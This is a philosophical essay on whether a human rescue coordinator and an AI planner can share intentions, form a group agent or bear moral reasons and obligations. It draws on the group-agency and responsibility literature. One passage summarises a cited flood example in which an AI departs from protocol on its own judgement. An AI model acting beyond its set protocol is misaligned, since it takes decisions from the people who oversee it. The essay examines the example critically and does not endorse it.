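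Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from something further, such as a promise. A quartet of Ayn Rand's admirers who insist that they owe each other nothing could still play well together. Gilbert answers with a story about Dee, a customer buying manufactured creatures to carry her furniture and play quartets for her. Creatures made to Bratman's design might change their minds and walk off, so Dee chooses Gilbert's, which understand that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone and that they risk a rebuke if they break it. Dee sets their goals, so on Gilbert's account a creature can be party to a joint commitment even if someone built it and somebody else sets its goals. But the creatures' commitments are to one another, not to Dee.

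An AI system could meet Gilbert's conditions more easily than Bratman's in one respect, because Gilbert doesn't require each party to personally want the shared goal. Marta and José might each secretly hope not to reach the bank, and reaching it would still be their collective goal. Likewise, a planner that really aimed at a high score could still be committed to the rescue. Gilbert also insists that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral ones, and that people who do something wicked together have them too. So the planner could owe Ana its help without being a moral agent, and Ana could owe it something without believing that it could suffer.

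It is less clear what Ana would gain by being owed the planner's help. If the planner stopped work, she could demand that it continue, but she could do that anyway as its user. Marta has no comparable authority over José. It would be a clearer test if a coordinator at the neighbouring station, with equal authority over the planner, told it to abandon Ana's search and help with her own. If the planner replied that it needed Ana's agreement first, it would be doing what a party to a joint commitment should do. But a booking system that prevents anyone else from booking a reserved tennis court behaves in much the same way without having committed itself to anybody.

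Ana would also seem to need the planner's agreement before giving up the search, which is stranger still because hardly anyone thinks that she wrongs a program by closing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this requirement too strong even between humans, and reports Abraham Roth's suggestion that each participant might be able to revise a shared plan alone when circumstances change. Gilbert also allows exceptions. Two people may agree to walk together only as long as it suits them both, or one may make clear at the outset that she will release the other on request. People could understand an AI assistant to be available on those terms.

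Ana would still owe the planner something until she ended the arrangement. If she secretly sent the boat to her brother and left the planner searching for the strangers, a human partner could complain that she should have told him. The planner could produce the same complaint, but on Gilbert's account it would have the standing to complain only if it had helped to create the commitment by expressing its readiness. The words "ready when you are" express readiness only if they come from something that can be ready. Joint commitment therefore requires the planner to have a mind of some sort, though it may not require the planner to want the rescue.

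### How many agents share the intention?

Gilbert describes the parties to a joint commitment as bound "as one" and thinks there is something they collectively ought to do. This comes close to treating the pair as a single agent, although two people who imitate a single endorser of a goal are still two people. Gilbert also distinguishes this "ought" from the moral one, so it doesn't follow that a rule such as "Every agent x ought not to lie" applies to the pair.

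On Bratman's account, sharing an intention does not change the number of agents. He calls the account "broadly individualistic" because it consists of each person's intentions and the relations between them. Ludwig stresses that the account needs no irreducible group agent to have the intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ludwig proposes to read "we" as a way of talking about each of the members, so that one event has more than one agent, although the word can suggest a group agent. If Ana radios "We're sending the boat north", there is one dispatch, and at most two agents are sending the boat.

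The encyclopedia also gives a reason not to explain shared intention by appeal to a larger agent. People who share an intention are committed to its end, and being part of a larger agent does not guarantee that commitment. For example, the United States once funded physics research to win the space race. A graduate student who lived on that money was part of the country but might not have cared who reached the moon first.

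Sharing an intention does not in itself create a further bearer of reasons, just as two people becoming neighbours does not add a third resident to the street. If the planner met every one of Bratman's conditions, it and Ana would share an intention to make the rescue, but the candidates for having reasons would still be Ana and the planner. The man on the raft would be her brother and not the planner's. The two rescuers in Dietz's case may also share an intention to save the strangers, but that alone would not show that the pair has a reason to save them. A pair might be a further bearer of reasons on some other ground, for instance if it had its own procedure for forming beliefs and reaching decisions.

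## When is a composite an agent in its own right?

People who share an intention are still separate agents, but a company seems to be something more, because it can keep to a policy that none of its present staff would have chosen. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such organisations are "unified rational agents over and above their individual members" (quoted in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, 2016).

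List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an intentional agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A man who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. A firm or a court can meet them too, if it has a procedure for forming beliefs, aims and decisions of its own. Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. List thinks that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers. Ana and the planner could therefore meet all of Bratman's conditions for a shared intention without becoming a group agent.

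### The launch rule

Suppose the station adopts a rule that the boat launches for a dinghy in distress only if the dinghy is within reach and the weather will hold. Ana, who knows the boat and the coast, decides whether the dinghy is within reach, and the planner decides whether the weather will hold. One evening they disagree about both questions.

| | Is the dinghy in reach? | Will the weather hold? | Launch? |
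|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | No | Yes | No |
| Composite | Yes (Ana's answer) | Yes (the planner's answer) | Yes |

The composite concludes that the boat should launch, though neither member believes it should. On another evening, Ana and the planner might both think the dinghy is out of reach. Each would again oppose launching, but this time so would the composite. So we can't work out the composite's view on launching from its members' views on launching, but we can from their views on reach and weather, together with the rule. List and Pettit think that, in general, members' contributions fix a group agent's attitudes taken as a whole, but not question by question.

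A composite's beliefs depend as much on how its members divide the labour as on what they think. If the planner decided the question of reach and Ana decided the question of weather, the composite would answer no to both, and the boat would stay in harbour. Two groups can therefore have different beliefs even when their members have the same individual beliefs.

The rule may well give the better answer even when it sends a boat to sea against the judgement of everyone consulted. Suppose that Ana is right 90% of the time about reach and 60% of the time about weather, that the planner is right 60% of the time about reach and 90% about weather, and that each condition has a 50% chance of holding before either gives an opinion. On her own judgement, Ana puts the chance that both conditions hold at 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The planner's figure is the same, so each is sensibly against launching. If their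 errors are independent and the two conditions don't affect each other, combining their opinions gives a chance of 6/7 for each condition. The chance that both hold is then 36/49, or about 73%.

But giving one good answer isn't enough to make a composite an agent. Suppose the crew then asks whether to pack for a storm, and Ana says yes because she expects bad weather. The boat has gone out on the assumption that the weather will hold, but with equipment chosen for a storm. A group agent needs a way to notice and resolve such conflicts. The station could refer every question about weather to the planner, or require Ana to check new orders against the log.

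### When Ana can overrule everything

Now suppose that Ana reviews every judgement and replaces any she disagrees with. The composite's answer about the weather becomes no, and the boat stays in harbour. On every question the composite believes whatever Ana believes after reading the planner's output, so the procedure is hers, and positing a second agent explains nothing more. This is true even if the planner persuades her nine times out of ten, because people take advice without merging with their advisers. If Ana instead approves every proposal unread, the procedure is the planner's, and the composite is again not a separate agent.

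The launch procedure can be distinct from Ana's own judgement even if she has the power to intervene. It is distinct if a launch can go ahead when she has considered the case and would have decided against it. For example, Ana might be able to suspend the launch rule in an emergency but otherwise let it run when she disagrees with the result, much as a judge applies a statute she would have voted against. Similarly, shareholders can replace a company's directors, but the company still makes decisions that the shareholders would not have made.

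### Could we do without the extra agent?

List's main argument for taking group agents literally is that we need them to explain what organisations do. Economists model a firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one would not help us explain anything further.

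This argument is weaker for a composite as small as Ana and the planner. Nobody can follow every exchange inside a multinational company, but anyone can explain the boat's launch by reading the launch rule and looking up two answers, without crediting the composite with any beliefs. A defender of the composite could reply that an explanation in terms of its beliefs covers more cases, because the boat would also have launched with a different coordinator and a different forecasting system that gave the same answers. This is an advantage only if the rule outlasts the particular people and programs that apply it.

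Jan Kulveit uses a similar test of usefulness in *Hierarchical Agency*, which concerns systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a real "superagent". A reader of Kulveit's post suggests a mathematical version of the test, in which several agents have "collective intent" if some single set of beliefs and goals would make their joint decision uniquely the best one. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing may be each player's best choice if he thinks the other would outguess him. But if both toss, they have no collective intent, because one agent controlling both coins would do at least as well by choosing the faces.

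If both players choose a face, however, they always pass, even if they have never communicated, because somebody could have wanted exactly that pair of faces. A single decision is therefore very poor evidence of a group agent. Better evidence would be a series of decisions that we could explain by one stable goal and a set of beliefs that changed sensibly in response to new evidence.

A more basic objection is that groups never really believe anything. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports Velasquez's distinction between intrinsic intentionality, which requires a conscious mind, and the "as-if" intentionality that we attribute to groups by analogy or for legal convenience. If Velasquez is right, the composite's belief that the weather will hold is a figure of speech for the planner's output and the rule that uses it. List's conditions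 for agency do not mention consciousness, so he and Velasquez disagree about what a belief is, not about how organisations work. A belief in List's sense is enough to explain why the boat went out, but it may not be enough to give the composite a moral reason. List himself thinks moral agency requires more than agency alone.

List also extends his account to AI. He describes group agents as artificial intelligence with social rather than electronic hardware, and thinks that agency can also have biological hardware, as it does in people and animals. If so, nothing obvious prevents one agent from having two kinds of hardware. He expects technology to blur the boundaries, but he sets aside hybrids such as drones with remote pilots, so he doesn't say when a person and a program make up one agent. His account does help to identify a composite's members. List observes that people constitute a group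 agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and to run. Ana helps to constitute the composite because her answer about reach is part of its decision, while the planner's designers are not members because they only helped to cause the composite to exist.

### One point of view

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, starts from the premise that a rational individual ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what they imply and rank its options consistently, so that it can judge what would be best, all things considered. She argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving this rational unity within a single point of view. On her account, human beings are not born with such a point of view but create one for projects that need it, and a project may take up part of a life, a whole life or parts of several lives.

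Rovane gives the example of a philosophy department designing its PhD programme. If the staff merely argue and vote, they can tell a student who asks about a requirement only that the vote went that way. If they instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what these support when taken together, the department can give the student its reasons, which may not match the reasoning of any one member of staff. Rovane holds that the department has then deliberated as one agent. She thinks it makes no difference that the staff had to talk to do this, because an agent is unified by the effort to reason as one, not by a single consciousness.

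By this standard, the launch rule makes a poor agent. If a crewman asks why he is going out when both Ana and the planner are against it, the only answer is that the rule produced that result. Nobody has asked why the planner judged the dinghy to be out of reach, or whether Ana has seen a squall that the forecast missed. If the two compared their evidence, Ana might well arrive at the 73% herself and favour launching. The composite would then have no belief that she lacked. Rovane can accept this, since she doesn't require a group agent to disagree with its members. But it makes the launch example less impressive, because a composite's belief is easiest to tell apart from its members' beliefs when they have talked too little to share a point of view.

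The planner may also be unable to do its part. For Rovane, a commitment is more than a disposition, because someone who fails to live up to her commitments criticises herself for it. A planner that corrects contradictions whenever it finds them has the right disposition but may lack the commitment. If only Ana has the commitment, the point of view seems to be hers, with the planner's forecasts among the things she considers. Rovane does not require agents to be made of any particular material, so a planner with commitments could qualify.

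Rovane (2014) argues that thoughts belonging to the department's point of view do not belong to the separate points of view of its staff, so each human being typically contains part of a group agent and an agent who is "somewhat smaller than human size". On this view, Ana's knowledge of the currents would belong to the composite, and her plans for repainting her kitchen would belong to a smaller agent. Rovane therefore calls it "unstable and untenable" for List and Pettit to treat groups as real agents while insisting that human beings remain natural persons.

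This is hard to believe of Ana. If she sends a crew out under a rule and worries about them all night, the same person seems to have done both. The judge who applies a statute she dislikes must keep two opinions apart, but she can compare them and decide to resign. Rovane could say that the judge creates a larger point of view when she compares them. But if people can do this whenever it matters, we have little reason to say they were smaller beforehand. We can accept Rovane's account of what unifies a group without accepting that Ana becomes smaller at the start of every shift.

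### The balance that nobody knows

A composite might not need a planner with commitments, or even one that is an agent. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, describe an electricity company whose automated system tracks what customers owe. To find out what the company believes about a customer's balance, we should look at the system, because the employees may have no beliefs about it. They conclude that a collective's attitudes can depend on things other than its members' attitudes, which they take List and Pettit to deny.

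Even very simple devices can contribute to a composite agent. Suppose that Uber installs sensors that go "ping" when it rains, so that it can increase prices before demand rises. A sensor has no desires and is hardly an agent, but its ping functions as a perception for the company. By contrast, many opinions held by a company's employees contribute nothing. Suppose Karl buys aeroplanes for an airline and has strong opinions about breakfast cereal. Those are not the airline's opinions, because they don't affect its decisions. The in-flight catering manager's opinions about cereal may be the airline's, because they can affect what it serves.

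Brouwer and colleagues decide what counts by imagining an ideal interpreter who knows every physical fact about a collective and its surroundings. The interpreter looks for the structure, beliefs and desires that together make the collective's behaviour as rational as possible. In the launch case, the interpreter would count Ana's answer about reach and the planner's answer about weather, but ignore what each thinks about the other question. The launch then makes sense as the act of something that wants to rescue people and believes it can.

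On their definition, a collective agent must have some elements that are agents themselves and whose agency helps explain what the whole does. Ana alone may meet this requirement. If so, the composite could be an agent even if the planner intends nothing and cannot share an intention with her.

Brouwer and colleagues argue against the alternative of treating the planner as an extension of Ana's own mind. They point out that we would not call a human doing the same job an extension of a colleague, and that it seems chauvinistic to treat a program differently without some further reason. This argument is persuasive when the planner settles a question itself, as it does under the launch rule. It is less persuasive when Ana asks for a forecast and makes up her own mind, since she would not form a group agent with a human forecaster she telephoned either.

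Brouwer and colleagues' theory is better at identifying what a composite believes than who or what belongs to it. The board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority can set subway fares only after its parliamentarian has gavelled it into session, yet the parliamentarian is not on the board. A company's lawyer can take a legal position on its behalf that nobody in the company understands. The theory lets us either count such people as parts of the collective or settle membership by the collective's own conventions. A principle about what x itself does needs a firmer answer, because we have to know whose acts are x's to apply it.

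### Three criteria for hybrids

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) offers criteria specifically for people and AI systems, and does not require the AI to be conscious:

1. Goal alignment: a unified set of goals guides all the components. The AI needn't understand human values, but it must act on them reliably.
2. Functional complementarity: the components contribute different abilities and together do what neither could do alone, as when a doctor's judgement of a patient's circumstances is combined with a program's reading of thousands of scans.
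3. Stable interactivity: the components keep working together dependably and adjust to each other as conditions change.

The paper defends these criteria against the objection that they let in too much, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. A scholar who relies on a search engine while writing an article gets a great deal of help from distant servers, but it would be absurd to count the servers as part of her mind. The paper replies that a component must be constitutive and not merely instrumental, which means it must be built into the system's processing so thoroughly that the system could not handle information in the same way without it. This requirement excludes a telephone directory. It less clearly excludes the search engine, since some scholars could hardly work without one, yet being indispensable to a person's work is not enough to make something part of an agent with her.

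The other objection is that a person and an AI can't really understand each other. A judge may feel the weight of a defendant's remorse, whereas a program only processes facts about it, so the judge is just using a tool. *Cognitive Integration* replies that collective agency needs reliable mutual adjustment rather than shared experience. For example, a radiologist learns when to distrust a program's confidence, and the program improves with the radiologist's corrections. This shows that the two can cooperate well without shared experience, but not that they have become one agent, and the paper itself insists that coordination isn't enough for agency.

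Its rescue example has a similar gap. During a flood, drones and human operators must choose between evacuating residents and dealing with a fire, and the AI departs from protocol to put evacuation first. *Cognitive Integration* attributes the decision to the whole system. But unless the operators' judgement also shaped the decision, it might equally show that the AI was an agent by itself or that the AI was faulty.

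Ana and a planner that she overrules at will could also meet all three criteria. They might share a goal, complement each other and work together smoothly for years while Ana made every decision. The paper adds that the human members keep control of the system's goals. The composite could still be a separate agent if they control its goals as shareholders do, by setting general aims. But if Ana decides what to aim for in each rescue, the composite has no goals apart from hers. So the three criteria describe a good working partnership, and a further agent also requires a procedure of the kind List and Pettit describe.

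### A query, a project and a post

A single query falls far short of making Ana and the planner an agent in their own right. If she asks when high water is and it answers 4.20, she learns the time and decides what to do about it. The exchange produces no belief that belongs to the pair and no aim that could guide a second decision.

A long project is a harder case. Suppose Ana and the planner spend six months rewriting the station's search plans and keep a shared file of their assumptions, decisions and reasons. In March they record that a tired crew should not search for more than four hours. By August Ana has forgotten this, but the planner, which has no memory of earlier sessions, finds it in the file and objects to a plan that needs six hours. The pair now has lasting beliefs and a way to detect conflicts among them.

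In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, so even a sponge larva has a little. They accept that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The search-plan project would do fairly well on two of the capacities, planning and learning from results, but badly on autonomy if nothing happens until Ana opens the file.

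It matters more whether she can delete an entry she dislikes. If she can, the file is an elaborate version of Otto's notebook. If she has agreed to leave the entry in force until someone has answered the reasons recorded with it, the file can hold her to a conclusion she would otherwise have dropped. A project run that way could qualify as an agent with a narrow purpose. Most projects probably don't qualify, because the person is free to rewrite the file whenever she likes.

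A standing role in an institution is the best candidate. The station could adopt the launch rule in writing, keep a log that binds later decisions, and give no coordinator the power to change the procedure during a shift. There would then be aims and beliefs that explained years of launches, including some that the coordinator on duty opposed.

But Ana will take holidays, and the station will one day replace the planner with a newer model, while the rule and the log stay in place. Brouwer and colleagues give the example of a bowling team that replaces Charles with Carl mid-championship and keeps the points it has already won. On their view, a collective lasts through such changes because a principle determines its members at each time. By that reasoning, the lasting agent is the station's dispatch desk, and Ana and the planner are only its present members. So even the arrangement that most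 clearly produces a new agent does not produce one made up of Ana and this planner in particular.

The original dispatch case is less formal. Ana and the planner talk until they have a destination, and then the order goes out. If the order can't go out until Ana is content with the destination, she never has to act on a decision she rejects, and we can explain every decision as hers, made with the help of a very good adviser. For the composite to be an agent that night, the station would need a procedure for choosing between the two places, and Ana would have to accept the result even if she would have sent the boat to her brother.

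## Can a composite have moral reasons if the AI alone cannot?

Suppose the station writes down such a procedure and Ana agrees to accept its results. The composite then has aims and beliefs that explain where the boat goes, but it might still have no moral reasons. A chess program has an aim and something like beliefs about the board, yet nobody thinks it has a reason to go easy on a nervous child. Ana can certainly have moral reasons, but if the planner can't, we need to know whether her abilities are enough for the composite to have them too.

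Philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents often have blame in mind, but an agent might have a moral reason without being open to blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that we use moral language with young children before they are full moral agents, and also make moral demands on bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A parent who tells a toddler that pulling the cat's tail hurts the cat gives him a reason to stop, even though no one would yet blame him for continuing.

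### Built to want something

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä focus on blame. They grant robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values, but argue that a robot's history could still prevent it from being responsible. They don't base their case on a missing ability because roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation.

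The argument relies on Alfred Mele's story of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but has concluded, after years of reflection, that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike, because of how each came to have her values.

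For Mele, a value is compelled if the agent can't shed it and did not arrange to acquire it. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot must have at least one compelled value, because it has no motivation to do anything, even to learn, unless its makers give it an objective, such as a reward function to maximise. The robot may learn things that surprise its makers, but the original objective guides the learning. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in that objective.

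People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. This reply is hard to defend, because they also accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent. A baby is born wanting food and comfort, can't shed these wants, and learns a great deal because of them.

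Unlike Beth, a newly built planner also has no earlier values for anyone to erase. It is more like Suzie, an example from Michael McKenna that Collins and de Haan (2023) use in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*. A god creates Suzie as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories and some values that she can't shed. Mele's more recent principle excuses agents when manipulators have suddenly replaced their long-standing values, so it does not excuse Suzie. McKenna's principle does, because she never had a chance to assess her values. Whether the planner's history excuses it therefore depends on which theory we accept of how history affects responsibility. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories.

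Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about blame, their argument does not extend to reasons. Suppose a friend of Beth's falls ill after the brainwashing. It may be unfair to blame Beth for staying at her desk, but she has as good a reason to visit as she would have had before the brainwashing. If the planner can't have moral reasons, a better explanation is Eggert's, that it can't recognise them as moral reasons, which would be equally true of a planner that nobody had designed.

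### Who controls the composite?

Hakli and Mäkelä also doubt that groups can be responsible in their own right. They argue that when a group's decisions depart from its members' opinions, as they can under the launch rule, this happens because the members wanted a procedure that allows it. The members also choose the group's purpose, and the group acts only through what they knowingly do. Since the members keep control, it would be unfair to blame the group itself.

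This argument does not carry over directly to robots, which can act without continuous human control. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue separately against the idea that collectives of people and machines can be responsible. They reject the view, which they associate with Hanson, that a machine could bear part of the responsibility, because anything that can't be a moral agent can't be partly responsible either.

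Their arguments about groups and robots can be combined to argue that the composite has no responsibility of its own. If Ana controls what happens, she is responsible for it. If the planner does something by itself, it is not responsible, because it acts on motives that engineers gave it.

But under the launch rule, Ana controls only the answer about reach, and she may not have chosen the rule. Collins and de Haan describe an organisation that has long put its workers' safety first. An outside administrator then imposes a new voting procedure, under which a committee votes separately on cutting safety engineers' hours, delaying maintenance and raising output. Each measure passes, although no member supports all three, and together they lead to several deaths. Collins and de Haan hold the organisation responsible even though outsiders changed how it decides, and they propose revising the theories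 of history to allow this.

That answers the point about control, but Collins and de Haan assume that their organisations can understand moral reasons and act on them. That ability is in doubt for a composite of a human and a program.

### Putting the reasons in

In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) hold that a group is a moral agent if moral reasons can play the role of desires in its decision-making procedure. Their account concerns obligations to act, rather than blame or obligations to feel something. People can recognise reasons that are not their own, so human members can work out which reasons apply to their group and design a procedure that takes account of them.

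Collins and Lawford-Smith have groups of people in mind, but their explanation requires only that someone supplies the right reasons at the right point, and a single person might do that.

The right point can be hard to find. Under the launch rule, the planner decides whether the weather will hold. Suppose it calculates a 75% chance of that. Someone still has to decide whether 75% is good enough to risk the lives of a crew for a stranger in a dinghy, which is a moral question even though the rule treats it as part of forecasting. If Ana and the crew have discussed this and set the threshold at 80%, the planner's "no" reflects a concern for the crew, even though it only compared two numbers. If a programmer chose 70% because it made the forecasts look decisive, the planner's answer is "yes" and nobody has considered the crew. Ana's moral understanding doesn't help in that case, because the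 rule leaves her to judge only reach.

This suggests the principle that a mixed group can have a moral reason only if members who can have moral reasons hold the roles its decisions depend on. One person in such a role could then be enough, while fifty people in the canteen would not be. But the principle is too strict if it requires a person in every such role when the group decides, since the 80% threshold still protects the crew after the people who set it have gone home.

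Storrs-Fox reaches a similar conclusion about culpability in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. He thinks an aircraft company can understand moral matters through its human members, and would not automatically lose this understanding if AI agents replaced some of them. But a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

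Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to leave out the AI agents and instead hold the human members responsible as a group, because the humans may not form an agent. The left-handed employees of a company don't usually form an agent of their own, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI wouldn't turn them into one. This argument works for a large company but not for the station, where leaving out the planner leaves only Ana, who is obviously an agent.

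A defender could answer that the composite responds to reasons that Ana can't respond to alone. The planner can calculate the danger to the crew, which Ana can't, but only Ana understands why that danger matters. Together they keep the boat in harbour because people might die.

A device can help someone respond to more reasons without having those reasons itself. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Riku, who often fails to notice that he has upset people and so can't consider what to do about it. A smart helmet that reads faces and voices lets him do both. They write A[E] for a person extended by a device that isn't autonomous and A+E for a collective, and they treat Riku as A[E]. If he has hurt someone's feelings, Riku has a reason to apologise, and there is no need to attribute a further reason to Riku and the helmet together. The helmet gave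 him information about other people's emotions, but he already wanted to take account of them before he had it.

Ana is in Riku's position whenever she has the final say. The launch rule is different, because we can't explain a launch she opposes as her response to her reasons. So the case for attributing moral reasons to the composite is strongest where it already has a procedure distinct from hers.

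### What ought we to do?

Two agents might also have an obligation together without forming a further agent. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson imagine two neighbours who approach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is trapped in one room and two in another. The neighbours can save the children in a room only if both go there, and they can't communicate. It seems clear that they ought to save the two children, although neither could do it alone.

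If Agnetha and Benny each ask "What ought I to do?", neither can settle the question. Agnetha should go to the second room if Benny does, but to the first room if he goes there. She could treat his choices as equally likely, in which case she would save an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 child by choosing the second room and only 0.5 by choosing the first. Blomberg and Petersson object that Benny can make the same calculation. Agnetha should then expect him to favour the second room, which contradicts her assumption.

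The difficulty disappears if each asks "What ought we to do?" Agnetha compares the combinations of actions open to them both, picks the best one and does her part in it. This is team reasoning. Blomberg and Petersson propose that several moral agents have an obligation together to do something if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Doing it brings about the morally best outcome available.
2. They are able to do it together in the circumstances.
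3. Each is able to see the situation from the group's perspective, reason as a team about what they ought to do, and identify this as something they could do together.

They need only have the abilities in the third condition, not use them. If Agnetha and Benny both refused to help because of the children's skin colour, they would still have had the obligation. But Blomberg and Petersson do connect obligation with blame. They think blaming people who could never reason as a team would be pointless, because such people couldn't learn from the blame to act differently next time. They conclude that such people would not have had the obligation.

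This account is about moral agents, each of whom must meet the third condition. If the planner can't be a moral agent, it and Ana have no joint obligation, however conscientious she is. This is consistent with Collins and Lawford-Smith, because they describe groups that have their own decision-making procedure. One competent member may be able to put moral reasons into such a procedure, but she can't do another member's share of the team reasoning.

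### From calculating to objecting

Suppose the planner only estimates drift, fuel and weather and compares the results with its thresholds, without considering what anyone ought to do. On Blomberg and Petersson's account, Ana and the planner then have no obligation together. Under the launch rule, the composite could still have moral reasons if people had built them into the thresholds. In the original dispatch case, where no order goes out until Ana is content with it, the composite has no reason on either account, and the reasons to save the people in the water are Ana's.

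Suppose the planner can raise moral objections. Ana chooses a route through rough water to save six minutes, and the planner objects that the crew have been at sea for ten hours and nobody has asked them about the risk. A simple filter could produce this objection whenever a shift exceeded nine hours, so we learn more from how the planner responds when Ana answers. If she says that the crew suggested the route themselves, it should withdraw the objection, or at least explain why their agreement is not enough. If she says that one of them is a trainee who doesn't know the water, it should object more strongly. A planner that did this reliably could bring moral reasons that Ana had missed into the composite's decisions.

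Objecting to Ana's plan is still different from reasoning as her partner. Suppose Ana directs the boat and the planner flies a drone with a searchlight, but the link between them has failed. Two people are in the water to the north and one to the south, and the boat can find people only where the drone lights up the sea. If the planner flies north, it may have reasoned as part of a team, or it may have followed a rule to go where there are the most people. But if both know that low tide keeps the boat from crossing the northern reef, a planner following that rule still flies north, whereas one that considers what the two of them can do together flies south.

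Even flying south isn't conclusive evidence of team reasoning. The planner might have predicted that Ana would send the boat south and decided to join her, as we might expect of a system trained to anticipate its users. That is individual reasoning, because the planner treats Ana's choice as a fact about its surroundings, like the tide, rather than as part of the decision to be made.

To meet Blomberg and Petersson's condition, an AI system would have to treat its own actions and its partner's as a single set of options. It would have to be able to work out its part in the best combination, and to do that part because it is what the two of them ought to do. It would also need a general grasp of the moral considerations involved, though not a correct moral view, since people with mistaken views have obligations too. And it would have to be able to learn from blame. Suppose Ana tells the planner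 the next morning that it left a man to drown by flying to the wrong place. The planner may qualify if it understands what it did wrong and acts differently on later nights, but probably not if it forgets the conversation and improves only when engineers retrain it.

None of these requirements mentions consciousness, although someone might think that grasping a moral consideration depends on it.

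Ana must also meet the condition, so she must be able to think of herself and the planner as "we". Blomberg and Petersson think that people usually take this perspective because circumstances prompt it, not because they choose it. Experimenters have induced it among people through membership of the same community, a common fate and face-to-face discussion. A planner shares no fate with a drowning man or a coordinator, but it can discuss the case, and that may be enough for some coordinators.

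### A day without Ana

Suppose Ana is out of reach on Tuesday, and the station lets the planner answer both questions in the launch rule and choose whom to pick up first. A motorboat sinks, leaving its skipper in the water and his passenger clinging to a buoy. The skipper radios that the station's boat should fetch the passenger first, although he is in greater danger himself. The station's procedure ranks people by danger, and nobody has thought to include a person's right to give up his place. The planner sends the boat to the skipper first.

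On Storrs-Fox's view, the composite is not culpable for this, because nobody's moral grasp could bear on the decision. It is less clear whether the composite had a reason to do as the skipper asked. A sleeping woman still has a reason to keep the promise she made the day before, so being temporarily unable to respond to a reason does not remove it. The composite's inability is also temporary, because Ana will be back on Wednesday. But the composite is sending out boats in the meantime, which makes it more like a sleepwalker, whom we don't expect to respond to reasons while he wanders about. If he knows he sleepwalks, though, he has a reason to lock the front door before he goes to bed. Similarly, the composite may have had a reason on Monday to arrange for someone to be on call.

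The composite could also lose its only source of moral judgement while Ana was still on duty, if she slipped into approving whatever the planner proposed. Something similar happens to Reko, another of Telakivi and colleagues' characters, who uses a cognitive assistant to plan his days and suggest replies to messages, until his choices come from the device rather than from him.

The ordinary launches on Tuesday are easier to defend. When the planner keeps the boat in harbour because the chance of good weather is below 80%, the composite is still responding to the reason that Ana and the crew built into the procedure. It can do this for a day or a month. But suppose Ana retired, nobody replaced her, and the planner applied the same threshold for ten years, even after the station had bought a much safer boat. The threshold would reflect what people once thought about a different risk, and nothing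 at the station could recognise that the reason for it had changed.

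## What would a composite be forbidden to do?

Suppose the station has its own procedure, people have built moral reasons into it, and Ana is on duty. Suppose also that she and the planner together are now a moral agent. Ana still may not lie, kill or break her promises, and one would expect the same prohibitions to apply to the composite.

Collins and Lawford-Smith defend that expectation for group agents in general. Their parity thesis is that groups can have the same kinds of obligation to act as individuals, and that these obligations count for just as much in determining what a group ought to do overall. They consider six kinds: keeping promises, not causing harm, giving up the benefits of injustice, favouring those one is close to, helping people in need, and putting past wrongs right. For each, they ask what an agent must be like to have the obligation and whether a group can be like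 that.

The duty not to harm is the easiest to extend to groups. Philosophers have usually justified it by the rights of the person at risk, as Locke did, or by the general good that observing it produces, as Mill did. Both justifications concern the people the duty protects, so neither depends on what kind of agent has the duty. A swimmer's right not to be run down holds against a ferry company as much as against a man in a speedboat. The group itself, and not only its members, must also be able to cause harm. Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that it can, because a group with its own decision procedure is the single author of what it does. Suppose Ana sets the boat's speed, the planner sets its course, and the wake swamps a dinghy that would have stayed afloat if either had chosen differently. Ana and the planner each contributed to the harm, but the composite chose both the speed and the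 course.

Having a purpose is a better excuse for not helping than for doing harm. A surgeon who lives for her work may skip a charity dinner, but she may not kill a visitor for his kidneys. Constraints might still seem to weigh less with a group, because people set it up for a purpose. Peter Singer holds that an art gallery would breach its founding deeds if it spent its funds on the global poor. By the same reasoning, a rescue station might have less reason than Ana to avoid a lie that would save a life. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that individuals also build their lives around ends, such as being a good parent, and that morality has to leave room for those too.

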